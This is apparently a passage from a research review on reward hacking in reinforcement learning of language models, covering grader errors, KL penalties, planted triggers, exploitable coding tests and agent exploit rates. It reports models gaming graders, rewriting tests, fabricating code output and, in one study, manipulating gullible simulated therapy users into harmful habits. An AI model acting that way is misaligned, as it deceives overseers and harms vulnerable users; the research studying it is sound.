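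The odds formula also assumes that the rest of the model's behavior stays fixed, which is a strong assumption under pass/fail grading. Suppose attempts that reason about the grader start with a 50.5% chance of passing and others with a 50% chance. If training can also change everything else in the answers, a small β makes nearly all attempts of both kinds pass. Reasoning about the grader then has almost no advantage left, and its odds rise only by a factor of 1.01, the ratio of the original pass rates, however small β is. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) describes the optimum of such training as a filter that favors accepted answers without changing their relative odds. Real training may not reach this optimum, and the paper's experiment on wrong answers shared across tasks departs from it in both directions.

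### Settings in recent recipes

Published recipes tend to use weak penalties. DAPO and Dr. GRPO have none, and neither does *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A*, though it builds the original model's answers into its training target. Gwak and Ritter use β = 0.001 with groups of eight and keep the division. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) also uses 0.001, with groups of four.

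*PrAg-PO* (2026) tested a penalty of 0.04, which it describes as the original setting in TRL, a widely used training library. This stronger penalty delayed the collapse of training but lowered accuracy considerably, so developers have a practical reason to avoid it. Egashira and colleagues say DAPO was TRL's default by the time of their experiments. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses 0.001 for school mathematics problems and 0.04 in small experiments from scratch, where GRPO collapsed without a penalty. The penalty in those small experiments compares the model with a recent copy of itself, so it slows each update but does not hold the model near its starting point.

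None of these papers sets β as high as 0.1. Most of them train small models, and the leading companies may use other settings. On the published evidence, though, β = 0.001 or no penalty is a better guide to current practice than β = 0.1, where the propensity is nearly unchanged.

DAPO, Gwak and Ritter, and the *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* also still divide by the group's standard deviation, and the last combines this with a KL penalty. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 Mistral report among the recipes that instead scale rewards across a whole batch, which would keep small gains small.

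Developers originally used the KL penalty to keep a model near the kinds of output on which a learned reward model was accurate. Liu and colleagues justify removing it on the grounds that a rule-based checker seemed to eliminate that concern. But this argument depends on the checker being as accurate on unfamiliar outputs as on familiar ones. If the checker has exploitable errors, removing the penalty also removes a restraint on the model's drift toward them.

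## Which grader errors can be exploited, and how common they are

A model cannot learn to trigger random grader errors, so it cannot exploit them, however frequent they are. Egashira and colleagues call an error random if it depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it depends on anything else about the question or the response.

A grader's false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers it passes, and its false-negative rate is the share of correct answers it fails. Both rates stay fixed throughout training if the errors are random noise, but they can change if the errors are systematic, because the model can learn to trigger errors that raise its reward and avoid those that lower it.

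### How random errors weaken the learning signal

Suppose a pass earns 1 and a fail earns 0. A correct answer then earns 1 minus the false-negative rate on average, and a wrong answer earns the false-positive rate. The difference between them is

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

Statisticians call J Youden's index. A perfect grader has a J of 1. A grader that passes 20% of wrong answers and fails 10% of correct ones has a J of 0.7, so correct answers earn 0.7 points more on average than wrong ones. Subtracting the group's average reward from both doesn't change this difference.

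Standard GRPO then divides by the standard deviation σ of the rewards, so the difference in advantage is J/σ. If half of all attempts are correct, a perfect grader gives a σ of 0.5 and a difference of 2. The grader with a J of 0.7 passes 55% of attempts, so σ is still about 0.5 and the difference falls to 1.4.

*Rate or Fate?* follows this effect through training. In its simplest model, p is the probability that the model answers a given problem wrongly, η is the learning rate, and

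rate of change of p = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

Only J can be negative, so its sign determines the direction of training. Wrong answers disappear if J is positive and become dominant if it is negative. If J is zero, training has no consistent direction. Noise that leaves J positive only slows training, which needs roughly twice as many steps at a J of 0.5.

The paper tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python problems and reversing some of the grader's verdicts at random. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

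| J | Wrong answers passed | Correct answers failed | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of learning changes where the formula predicts. But the runs stopped after 1,410 updates, so they cannot show whether the noisy ones would eventually have caught up.

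Of the two graders with a J of 0.3, the one that passed wrong answers did worse. The division by σ may explain this. If the model solved every problem 12.8% of the time, the difference in advantage between correct and wrong answers in groups of eight would be about 0.75 under the grader that fails correct answers and 0.60 under the other, because rare rewards have a small standard deviation. The paper instead cites its formulas for late training, but those predict faster progress under the grader without false negatives, which did worse.

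Random errors also raise the break-even point slightly. If noise affects every verdict equally, it multiplies g, b and l by J and leaves the token cost unchanged. With the starting values used earlier, a J of 0.7 raises the break-even point from 12.7% to 14.3%.

### Where random noise did more than slow training

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their 58 studies that random errors mostly slow learning, but they also list exceptions. When Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30%, although J was still 0.4.

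Noise on single attempts can hurt training more than noise on whole groups. Plesner and colleagues found that reversing the rewards of up to 15% of groups left the best validation score within 2 points of the clean run, while reversing 10% of individual attempts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. One possible reason is that a group with tied rewards stays tied when all of them are reversed, but reversing a single attempt can break the tie and produce a full-sized update in a random direction.

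El Mansouri and colleagues saw losses from 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. They trained for a fixed length, with a KL penalty and without clipping, a limit on how far one update can move the model. Adding clipping back raised the noisy result by about 6 points in a short test. The KL penalty could also make some of the loss permanent. *Rate or Fate?* shows that under such a penalty, a smaller positive J leaves the model closer to where it started, so longer training might not close the gap.

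In other experiments, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, even though they carried no information (J was zero). Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and the Qwen gains largely vanished on problems from 2025. Gupta and Joshi list several competing explanations. Clipping may have amplified habits the model already had, or the model may have seen the benchmark before, since it could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text. Either way, J alone does not predict the result when a model starts with strong habits.

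### Planting errors in a correct grader

Egashira and colleagues studied systematic errors by planting them in an otherwise correct grader. The questions were sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, with 64 questions per step and four attempts at each question. Before training, both models answered roughly 20% of questions correctly. The table gives the models' accuracy on new questions after training.

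| Grader during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Fails half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Fails correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passes anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

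Systematic false negatives did little lasting damage here, because the models learned to avoid them. When the grader failed answers in a common format, the models dropped the format and then improved as usual. In an extreme test, the grader failed every correct answer written in English, which at first was almost all of them. Qwen switched to Chinese and then learned the arithmetic, while OLMo found a way to confuse the language detector.

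Systematic false positives did more harm. When the grader accepted near misses, almost every wrong answer was passing by about step 50. Most groups then had identical rewards, so their advantages were zero and accuracy stopped rising, which Egashira and colleagues call a plateau.

Both trigger words earned full reward, but they affected accuracy differently because each came with its own way of answering. Models trained to write "Certainly" put it at the start of a mostly correct calculation. Models trained to write "python" skipped the arithmetic, wrote code they could not run, and made up its output, so their accuracy collapsed. The same pattern appeared in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model and when the small-model runs were repeated with three random seeds.

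### Conditional advantage and initial frequency

Egashira and colleagues measure how well a trigger goes with good work by its conditional advantage:

C(t) = average of A*(y) over all outputs y that contain the trigger t

Here A*(y) is the advantage the output would have under a correct grader. Suppose four of eight attempts are correct, so correct answers have an advantage of 1 and wrong answers have an advantage of −1. If the trigger appears in two attempts, C is 1 when both are correct, 0 when only one is, and −1 when both are wrong.

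They then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a grader that passed any output containing a particular three-word phrase. Each phrase had appeared in 5% to 15% of the model's outputs before training. Four of the runs show the pattern.

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Share correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
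| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct work, even if fairly rare at first, and accuracy then reached a plateau. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage caused collapse if common and tended to disappear if rare. "Reason step by" and "let me verify" had nearly the same conditional advantage, but "reason step by" was about twice as common, and in its case the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering.

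Frequency may matter so much because wrong answers with the trigger compete with correct answers. Both earn full reward, so whichever the model produces more often at the start can spread faster and fill the groups first.

A low error rate at the start is therefore weak evidence that training will go well. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of outputs, and about 84% of outputs were wrong, so the grader passed at most 15% of wrong answers at first. J was at least 0.85, which should allow fast learning under the random-error formula, yet accuracy fell to 2%. A grader that passed half of all wrong answers at random lowered OLMo's accuracy by only six points. In another comparison, a grader that accepted near misses on only one side of the true value passed fewer wrong answers than one that accepted them on both sides, but it did more damage.

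### When a planted error goes unexploited

The appendix to the same paper tests triggers that work only some of the time. When "python" worked 80% of the time, training slowed considerably but did not fully collapse. Qwen's accuracy fell at first, then began to recover after about step 100. When "python" worked 50% of the time, the models did not exploit it and training was nearly normal. Results for "Certainly" and near misses also improved as the error became less reliable, but the appendix does not report that the models ignored those errors.

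The rewards suggest that the half-working trigger failed because honest attempts eventually earned more. A wrong answer with this trigger earns 0.5 on average. An honest attempt earns about 0.2 at the start of training, so the trigger earns more at first, but honest attempts overtake it once the model gets over half of the sums right. With the 80% trigger, that point comes much later. In the break-even inequality, g shrinks as the model's honest skill grows and can become negative. Gupta and Joshi attribute the failure to a low conditional advantage, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because conditional advantage uses the correct grader's verdicts and does not depend on how often the trigger works.

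Some errors are hard for a model to trigger reliably. When the grader passed any answer of a certain length, the false-positive rate mostly stayed below 30% and training was only slower. The rate rose to around 50% when the range of accepted lengths was wide. Lengths near 300, the typical length of the model's own answers, were also easier to exploit.

A model may also never produce the trigger. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so it learned as if the grader were correct. This instruction-tuned model also responded differently to near misses. It collapsed at most of the tolerances tested, where the base models only plateaued.

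The planted errors applied to every question, so models could exploit them with a simple habit, without thinking about the grader. The errors also depended on phrases that were already fairly common. Even the rarer phrases in the table appeared in more than 5% of outputs, so these runs provide little evidence about a strategy that models initially use in one attempt in 10,000.

### Errors in real graders and their effect on training

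Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. They argue that the outcome depends on whether the model can find the error and reproduce it. The planted errors support this, as do several studies of naturally faulty graders. With one susceptible judge model, 94% of a model's outputs became the same empty phrase. With another, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into blank answers.

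Other natural errors had almost no effect. Zhang trained a model on programming problems with incomplete tests, which raised its training reward by 8.4 points but changed its accuracy on separate problems by only 0.2 points. The share of false positives did not grow over 800 steps. In a study of rubric graders with eight planted biases, models began to exploit six of the biases after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two.

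Systematic errors can also do harm without being exploitable. Zhu and Kang replaced correct answer keys with wrong answers that the model tended to give. This lowered performance by 1.5 points on average when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. The model could not choose which questions had a wrong key, so there was no strategy for it to learn from them.

The evidence for the survey's conclusion is narrow. Of the 46 training studies it covers, 44 use a Qwen model, and most of the tasks are mathematical. The survey found no training studies of agents that use tools on long tasks, and the available evidence about those agents comes from audits.

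### Error rates of answer checkers and tests

Programs that compare an answer with a key err mostly by rejecting correct answers. On MATH-500, one such checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model in the same role accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, which gives a J of about 0.5.

False positives can be concentrated in one kind of answer, which an average error rate doesn't show. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) tested an open-source mathematics checker on 60 answers chosen to be wrong by a stricter standard than the checker's own. The checker passed 10 of them, which were all the wrong answers in one category. Ray therefore describes false positives as structured regions rather than random mistakes. If a model gave only wrong answers of that kind, the checker's error rate would be 100% instead of the 17%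 average.

Software tests more often err by accepting wrong work. SWE-bench Verified is a collection of real bug reports with tests that check proposed fixes, or patches. The survey reports that an attacker found a known-wrong patch that passed on 28.5% of sampled tasks. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) has since revised this figure to 22.4%, or 11 of 49 tasks, because the earlier count included three tasks on which the supposedly wrong patches were the correct fix.

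The rate also depends on which model is looking for exploitable errors and what it can see. The 22.4% came from Claude Sonnet 4, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 57.8% of the same tasks. Both models saw the tests that the fix had to pass and part of the correct fix. Without that part of the fix, Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 32.0%.

These figures include any patch that behaves differently from the correct fix on some input, and a few of those patches may be valid alternatives. Counting only differences on inputs described in the bug report lowers the three rates to 8.2%, 21.8% and 10.2%. The 49 tasks come from just two software projects.

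Rajan applied similar checks to other benchmarks and to attempts that had already passed their tests.

| What Rajan checked | Share with a wrong solution that passes |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro V2, 100 tasks under attack | 23% |
| DeepSWE 1.1, 112 tasks under attack | 8.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1, 62 tasks under attack | 3.2% |
| SWE-smith training data, 873 passing attempts | 6.9% |
| R2E-Gym training data, 485 passing attempts | 5.4% |
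| Open-SWE-Traces training data, 384 passing attempts | 2.3% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 leaderboard, 1,344 passing attempts | 0.9% |

The first three rows show how many tasks permit an exploit, and the last four show how often models' passing work was wrong. Language models made the final judgments about the passing attempts, and reviews by two different models gave SWE-smith figures from 6.4% to 10.5%. The wrong attempts include partial fixes and honest mistakes as well as patches tailored to a particular test. All of them passed, so a model trained on this data would learn from them, and other studies have found that a new model can pick up hacking from its training data.

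Graders can also be hard to exploit. Rajan had an AI agent spend up to an hour on each of 61 scientific tasks trying to get a wrong result past the grader, and the agent failed on all of them.

### Exploit rates of models working as agents

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often 13 models took illegitimate shortcuts in multi-step jobs such as processing data and speeding up programs. The rates ranged from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and from 1.2% to 22.3% on harder versions of the jobs. The survey's range of 0% to 22.3% combines both sets of results.

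These rates reflect the models more than the graders. DeepSeek-V3, which shares its architecture and initial training with R1-Zero but had much less reinforcement learning, took shortcuts in 0.6% of cases on the same jobs. Every model's rate rose on the harder versions, which offered the same shortcuts but took about twice as many steps to solve honestly, so the gain from using a shortcut was probably larger. Closing off common shortcuts cut the average rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without significantly changing how many jobs the models completed.

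Thaman also counted failed attempts and runs that reached the right answer, so a recorded shortcut did not necessarily earn any reward. Where the models' reasoning was visible, they explicitly justified 72% of the exploits. In some cases they discussed what the checker would verify, while in others they argued only that the shortcut was efficient, so the 72% does not measure how often they reasoned about the grader.

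Reported rates can be much higher on particular tasks. The evaluation group METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to exploit the grading in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one coding test, according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that such figures are specific to the task and the software around the model. It recommends that researchers report whether the model could see the tests, how many runs they made, how they decided what counted as an exploit, and whether the behavior continued after they closed the loophole.

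### Weak and strong judges

For open-ended work, developers often give a judge model a rubric, a list of criteria that a good response should meet. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared judges with a panel of three leading models. GPT-4o-mini, their weak judge, wrongly credited 10.3% of criteria on medical questions and 19.8% on science questions. GPT-OSS-120B, their strong judge, wrongly credited 4.8% and 5.5%. These are percentages of all criteria, including those the response met, so each judge must have wrongly credited a higher percentage of the unmet criteria.

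They then used each judge to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Every 25 steps, they measured what share of the criteria newly credited by the judge the whole panel rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The weak judge's scores kept rising after the panel's had leveled off. Two larger Qwen models showed the same pattern on medical questions.

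The weak judge made much the same kinds of mistake throughout training, but the model's responses came to contain more of what triggered them. An audit of the judge on the model's original responses would have found the types of error but underestimated how often they would later affect the reward.

### Why none of these rates is f

In the break-even inequality, f is the share of episodes with an exploitable error, while a false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the grader passes, and the two can be very different. In the experiment with "reason step by", the grader passed at most 15% of wrong answers at first, but f was 100% because every episode had the same loophole. If a grader passes half of all wrong answers at random, its false-positive rate is 50%, but f is zero because none of those errors can be exploited.

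Attack rates come closer to f because they count tasks, but they also depend on the attacker's skill. An attacker's success rate is roughly f × h, where h is its chance of finding an error. When Rajan stopped showing Sonnet 5.5 part of the correct fix, the model's success rate fell from 57.8% to 32.0%, although f did not change. A model in training usually cannot see hidden tests, which lowers h, but it may get many attempts at similar tasks.

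The share of passing attempts that are wrong is a less direct measure of f. It depends on how often models tried an exploit or made a mistake that the tests missed, and it leaves out loopholes that no attempt used.

Exploits may also gain less on exploitable tasks than they would on others. Across 134 entries on the SWE-bench leaderboard, models passed the tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could exploit 63.5% of the time, compared with 25.7% for the rest. Rajan finds that this is mostly because the exploitable tasks are easier to pass in general. If honest attempts pass 63.5% of the time, an exploit that always passes gains only 0.365 points on average.

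The attack rates can still give a rough sense of scale if the benchmarks resemble training tasks and a model in training would find the same errors as the attacker. With h set to 1 and the other starting values unchanged, the break-even frequency is 6.7%. The attack rate is well above that on SWE-bench Pro V2 (23%), slightly above it on DeepSWE (8.0%), and below it on Terminal-Bench (3.2%). Lowering the gain from 0.5 to 0.365 raises the break-even frequency to 9.0%, which is above DeepSWE's rate too.

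## How honestly graded episodes push back

Most of Rajan's attacks on coding benchmarks failed, so in most episodes of training on similar tasks, an exploit would probably earn nothing and might make the model fail a task it would otherwise have passed. The misfire term in the break-even inequality, (1 − f)·m·l, accounts for this loss.

The loss also affects the model's behavior on other tasks, because the model uses the same weights for all of them. In the date example, the model becomes more likely to leave out checks for impossible dates each time a program passes without one, and less likely each time the tests include 30 February. The latter effect extends even to tasks whose tests would not catch the omission.

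### What a failed exploit loses

Suppose honest attempts pass with probability V, and an exploit always passes where the grader has the flaw it targets and always fails elsewhere. If nearly all the other attempts in a group are honest, the exploit's advantage is about 1 − V where it works and −V where it fails. One success offsets one failure when V is 0.5, but when V is 0.9, a success gains 0.1 and a failure loses 0.9, so the exploit needs nine successes to offset one failure.

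As the model gets better at honest work, the gain g in the break-even inequality therefore shrinks and the loss l grows. The earlier starting values, a gain and a loss of 0.5 each, fit a pass rate of 50% and give a break-even frequency of 12.7%. Raising the pass rate to 90%, with the other values unchanged, raises the break-even frequency to 58%.

For a model that tries the exploit on every task, at no cost in tokens, the average advantage is

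f(1 − V) − (1 − f)V = f − V

Such an exploit spreads only if it works on a larger share of tasks than honest attempts pass.

### The same wrong answer on one problem or on all of them

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li and colleagues tested opposing effects of this kind in a setting small enough to calculate the probability of every possible answer. The model had to multiply two numbers from 2 to 9, which gives 64 problems, and write the product as two digits. It was a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with only about 100,000 parameters. On each problem the grader accepted the correct product and one particular wrong answer, so in every version of the experiment it passed 1 of the 99 possible wrong answers.

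The researchers varied the universality of the error, which is the share of problems on which the grader accepts the same wrong answer. The accepted wrong answers ranged from a different one for each problem to a single one for all 64. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on a mixture of answers that included a small share of the accepted wrong ones, so the model did not have to discover them. After this initial training, it answered 44% of problems correctly, and wrong answers made up 12.8% of its rewarded answers.

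After reinforcement learning, this hacked share had fallen to 0.025 and accuracy was 97.4% when each wrong answer worked on only one problem. When one wrong answer worked on all 64, the hacked share ended at 0.160 and accuracy was 84.0%. A related experiment varied universality (the number of problems on which one wrong answer works) and the false-positive rate, each eightfold. Universality explained 43% of the variation in the odds of hacking, and the false-positive rate explained 12%.

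The 0.160 figure is an average over ten runs that ended between 0.02 and 0.56. Their median was 0.11, slightly below the starting share. The experiment therefore clearly shows that training suppressed the universal error less, but it doesn't clearly show that training made the error more common than at the start.

To test whether shared weights were responsible, the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the network, so that training on one problem could not affect another. Whether one wrong answer worked everywhere then made almost no difference. When it did, the hacked share still fell by 0.090, and accuracy reached 95.9%.

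Separate copies also suppressed the wrong answers that worked on only one problem, so honest grading elsewhere does not explain the whole fall to 0.025. On most problems the correct answer starts out more likely than the wrong one, and training tends to widen that lead. The hacked share was close to its floor with or without shared weights, but sharing them cut the odds of the wrong answer against the correct one to, on average, about 37% of their level in the separate copies.

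### A threshold that rises with the pass rate

Li and colleagues also derive a rule for when training on all the problems pushes a wrong answer up. To leading order, its log-odds against the correct answer change in proportion to

u_eff − V

Here V is the model's current pass rate, including wrong answers that the grader accepts. The term u_eff is a weighted share of the problems on which the grader accepts the wrong answer. A problem has more weight if the model is more likely to give the wrong answer there, and if an update on it has a larger effect on the wrong answer elsewhere. If all the weights are equal, u_eff is the universality, and the rule matches the f − V calculation above.

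The pass rate started at about 0.475. The updates would therefore make a wrong answer with a weighted share of 0.6 more likely at first, then less likely once the pass rate exceeded 0.6. This can happen without the model becoming more honest, because accepted wrong answers also raise the pass rate. If the grader accepts a wrong answer on every problem, its share is 1. The pass rate can approach 1 but not exceed it, so no problem ever lowers that answer's probability.

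Because of the weights, a narrow error can survive better than its universality suggests. In the main experiment, initial training had taught the model to give each wrong answer mostly on problems where the grader would accept it. A wrong answer accepted on only one problem had a probability of about 3.3% on that problem and 0.5% on the others. Based on these probabilities alone, its weighted share was 0.09, while its universality was 1/64, or 0.016.

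In a follow-up, the researchers started from a model that gave the wrong answer about equally often on every problem, and changed only where the grader accepted it. At their standard step size, training suppressed the answer at every universality below 1. Even when the grader accepted it on half of the problems, the hacked share fell by 0.069 more than in a control where each problem had its own parameters. Training on the problems where the grader rejected the answer also made it less frequent on the problems where the grader accepted it.

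The rule is only a rough guide. It describes one route by which training on one problem affects another, and the other routes are about as strong. The direction it predicted matched the exact effect of the other problems in 93% of averages over several problems, but on only 70% of individual problems. It also describes only the direction of the next update, and Li and colleagues warn that it does not predict where a whole training run will end.

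### Larger steps can reverse the result

The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, changed the outcome more than the choice between a narrow and a universal error did in the main comparison. The table shows how far the hacked share moved from its starting value with Adam, a common training algorithm.

| Learning rate | Wrong answer works on one problem | Wrong answer works on all problems |
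|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 |
| 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 |
| 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 |

The main result used the smallest learning rate whose reward came within 0.001 of the best. That learning rate was usually 0.001. At three times that rate, the universal error became much more common in all ten runs. At ten times the original rate, even wrong answers that worked on only one problem became more common in all ten runs, although the other 63 problems were graded honestly. Accuracy in that version fell to 27.5%.

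Larger learning rates made the accepted wrong answers more common even without shared weights. In a control with separate parameters for each problem, the hacked share hardly changed at the two smallest learning rates, then rose by about 0.02 at 0.003 and 0.11 at 0.01, whether the error was narrow or universal. But at every learning rate where training with shared weights did not break down, the universal error ended up more common than the narrow one.

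Other algorithms gave the same ordering. With GRPO and groups of eight, the hacked share fell by 0.103 for the narrowest error and rose by 0.663 for the universal one. It switched from falling to rising at a universality of about 0.27, compared with about 0.07 under plain gradient descent, where a universal error ended with every rewarded answer wrong. Because this threshold depends on the algorithm, a developer who knows only an error's universality cannot predict whether honest grading will contain it.

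A KL penalty holds the model near its starting point, which restrains both an exploit and the push-back from honestly graded episodes. In the runs where each wrong answer worked on one problem, raising the penalty's coefficient, β, to 0.3 returned the hacked share to its starting level, but accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%.

Li and colleagues also compared two repairs to a grader that accepted two wrong answers on each of 64 problems, one shared by every problem and one specific to that problem. One repair removed the shared answer from all 64 problems and the other removed the 64 specific answers, so both fixed the same number of errors. At a learning rate of 0.001, accuracy was 8 points higher after removing the shared answer than after removing the specific ones, and at 0.003 it was 38 points higher. The control without shared weights also showed a 6-point gap at 0.001.

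These results come from one tiny network that trained repeatedly on the same 64 problems. The researchers planted the wrong answers, and each shared error was a single two-digit string. In a language model, the equivalent would be a common kind of error, such as writing special code for the visible tests. Nobody has measured the weighted share for such errors.

### A correct grader on some of the steps

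Honest grading can also come from a better grader on the same tasks. In their arithmetic tasks with planted grading errors, Egashira and colleagues switched between the faulty grader and a correct one during training. The questions looked the same under both graders, so the model could not tell which one would score its answer.

Some of the planted errors had made accuracy level off too early. Using the correct grader on one step in ten turned most of that plateau into a delay, and accuracy kept improving. Where the error had made accuracy collapse, using the correct grader on one step in ten slowed the collapse only slightly, but using it on one step in two prevented it.

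The likely reason is the same as for a trigger that works only some of the time. If the correct grader is used on one step in ten, a wrong answer containing the trigger still earns 0.9 on average, so honest attempts would have to be right more than 90% of the time to earn more. If the correct grader is used on every other step, they need to be right only about half the time.

In most cases, though, the model learned to do the arithmetic and kept including the trigger, so the faulty grader ended up passing nearly everything. On the steps with that grader, all attempts at a question then got the same score, so only the steps with the correct grader still provided a training signal. Those steps rewarded accuracy but gave the model no reason to drop a harmless trigger. In the inequality, l was close to zero for a response that contained both the trigger and the right answer.

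The experiment shows that a small amount of honest grading can rescue a skill without removing the habit that exploits the grader. A habit of reasoning about the grader could also survive, as long as it did not make the model fail honestly graded tasks. The rescue also required a perfectly correct grader, which developers often do not have.

### When 2% of users are exploitable

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found an exploit that survived even though it worked on very few users. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, to please simulated users who came to a therapy chatbot with problems such as gambling or smoking. A second model played the users and rated each reply.

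Most users gave sensible feedback, but the exploitable ones gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged the habits they had come to discuss. Before each conversation, the chatbot received notes that described the user as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot if they were exploitable, and as independent if they were not.

When only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users and behaved normally with the rest. The trained model scored about the same as the original on public tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). A developer who checked its average behavior would probably have missed the problem.

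Honest feedback from 98% of users failed to remove the behavior because the model rarely showed it to them. An independent user would give a low rating to a reply that encourages gambling, but a model that reads the notes correctly never sends that user such a reply. Training on those users therefore reinforces good replies to them but does little to discourage bad replies to others.

The model did not need to be told that some users were gullible to learn the harmful behavior. In a follow-up with equal numbers of exploitable and other users, the notes differed only in the user's favorite color, which was red for exploitable users and blue for the rest. The model learned the harmful behavior faster than it had from the original notes. Williams and colleagues suggest that being told a user was gullible may have made the model more careful at first.

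Weaker cues made the model less selective. When the notes were missing and the users' messages revealed little, the model struggled to tell users apart in one exchange but managed it in two. In another version, the opening messages were identical, so the model could identify exploitable users only from what they wrote later. After training, 75% of its conversations with exploitable users and 20% of its conversations with others were harmful. The researchers expected these rates to depend on the mix of users, because a model unsure whom it is talking to has to weigh the possible reward against the risk.

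Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did little to reduce harmful behavior in the therapy conversations, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. These examples came from other conversations, so they are a different kind of honest feedback. Adding them did make the trained models look better on the public tests.

The training method may have contributed to the rare users' large influence. Williams and colleagues used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from separate sets of good and bad examples. In each round, they kept the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as good examples. If they selected from all users' conversations together, and if every successful manipulation was among the best-rated, 2% of users could have supplied almost a third of the good examples. GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so it has no such selection step.

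### Later tests of cues

No later study appears to have repeated the experiment with so few exploitable users, but two from 2026 tested how cues limit the effect of honest grading. In both, exploitable or rewarded cases made up half of the relevant training prompts, so the studies support the idea of targeting but not the 2% figure.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, on requests it should refuse. Each request appeared once in plain form and once in an unusual style. The grader rewarded the model for complying with requests in the unusual style and penalized it for complying with plain ones. After 60 steps, compliance with new requests in that style rose from 8% to 82%, while compliance with plain requests barely changed. The penalties prevented compliance from spreading to plain requests, but they did not stop the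 model from learning to comply where the grader rewarded it.

Khursheed and colleagues also tested whether good behavior in one kind of task would limit cheating in another. They trained models on coding tasks with exploitable tests and added questions about following a written set of rules, including a rule against gaming evaluations. A judge model rewarded answers that followed the rules. Answers to these questions made up about a quarter of the text the models generated in training, but the added questions did not reduce cheating on separate coding tests. All the coding tasks in training were exploitable, so the experiment included no honest grading of code. The researchers note that more of these questions, or questions that resembled the coding tasks, might have worked better.

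*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to combine a list of numbers into an arithmetic expression with a given value. The model also returned the test that would check its answer, so it could cheat by rewriting the test. When this worked on every prompt, two of three ordinary training runs collapsed. In another version, cheating failed on half of the prompts, which stated that the grader would ignore any changes to the test. The model kept learning the arithmetic from those prompts, even when it always cheated on the others.

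Removing a clear cue had the opposite effect in a separate experiment with a much smaller model. The task was to sort a list of numbers, and cheating worked on half of the prompts. In the original version, the other half also asked for only the sorted list. Ward and colleagues removed that request, so the only remaining sign that cheating would not work was a subtle one, that the largest number came first in the list. The model did not pick up on this and tried to cheat on every prompt, so it never learned to sort.

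The f − V calculation suggests why honest grading failed to suppress a behavior that the model applied everywhere. Cheating worked on 50% of prompts. If the small model could rarely sort a list correctly at the start, V was well below 50%, and the model lost almost nothing by cheating where it didn't work, because an honest attempt would probably have failed too. Cheating could then have replaced honest attempts before the model learned to sort well enough for them to earn as much reward. A model that could already sort most lists would have lost much more on the prompts where cheating failed.

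### Telling episodes apart

These results suggest that honest grading suppresses a behavior that a model applies everywhere, provided that honest attempts pass often enough. It seems to have much less effect on a behavior that appears only with a reliable cue. This is an inference from experiments with different models, tasks and algorithms. No experiment has varied both the share of honestly graded episodes and the clarity of the cue.

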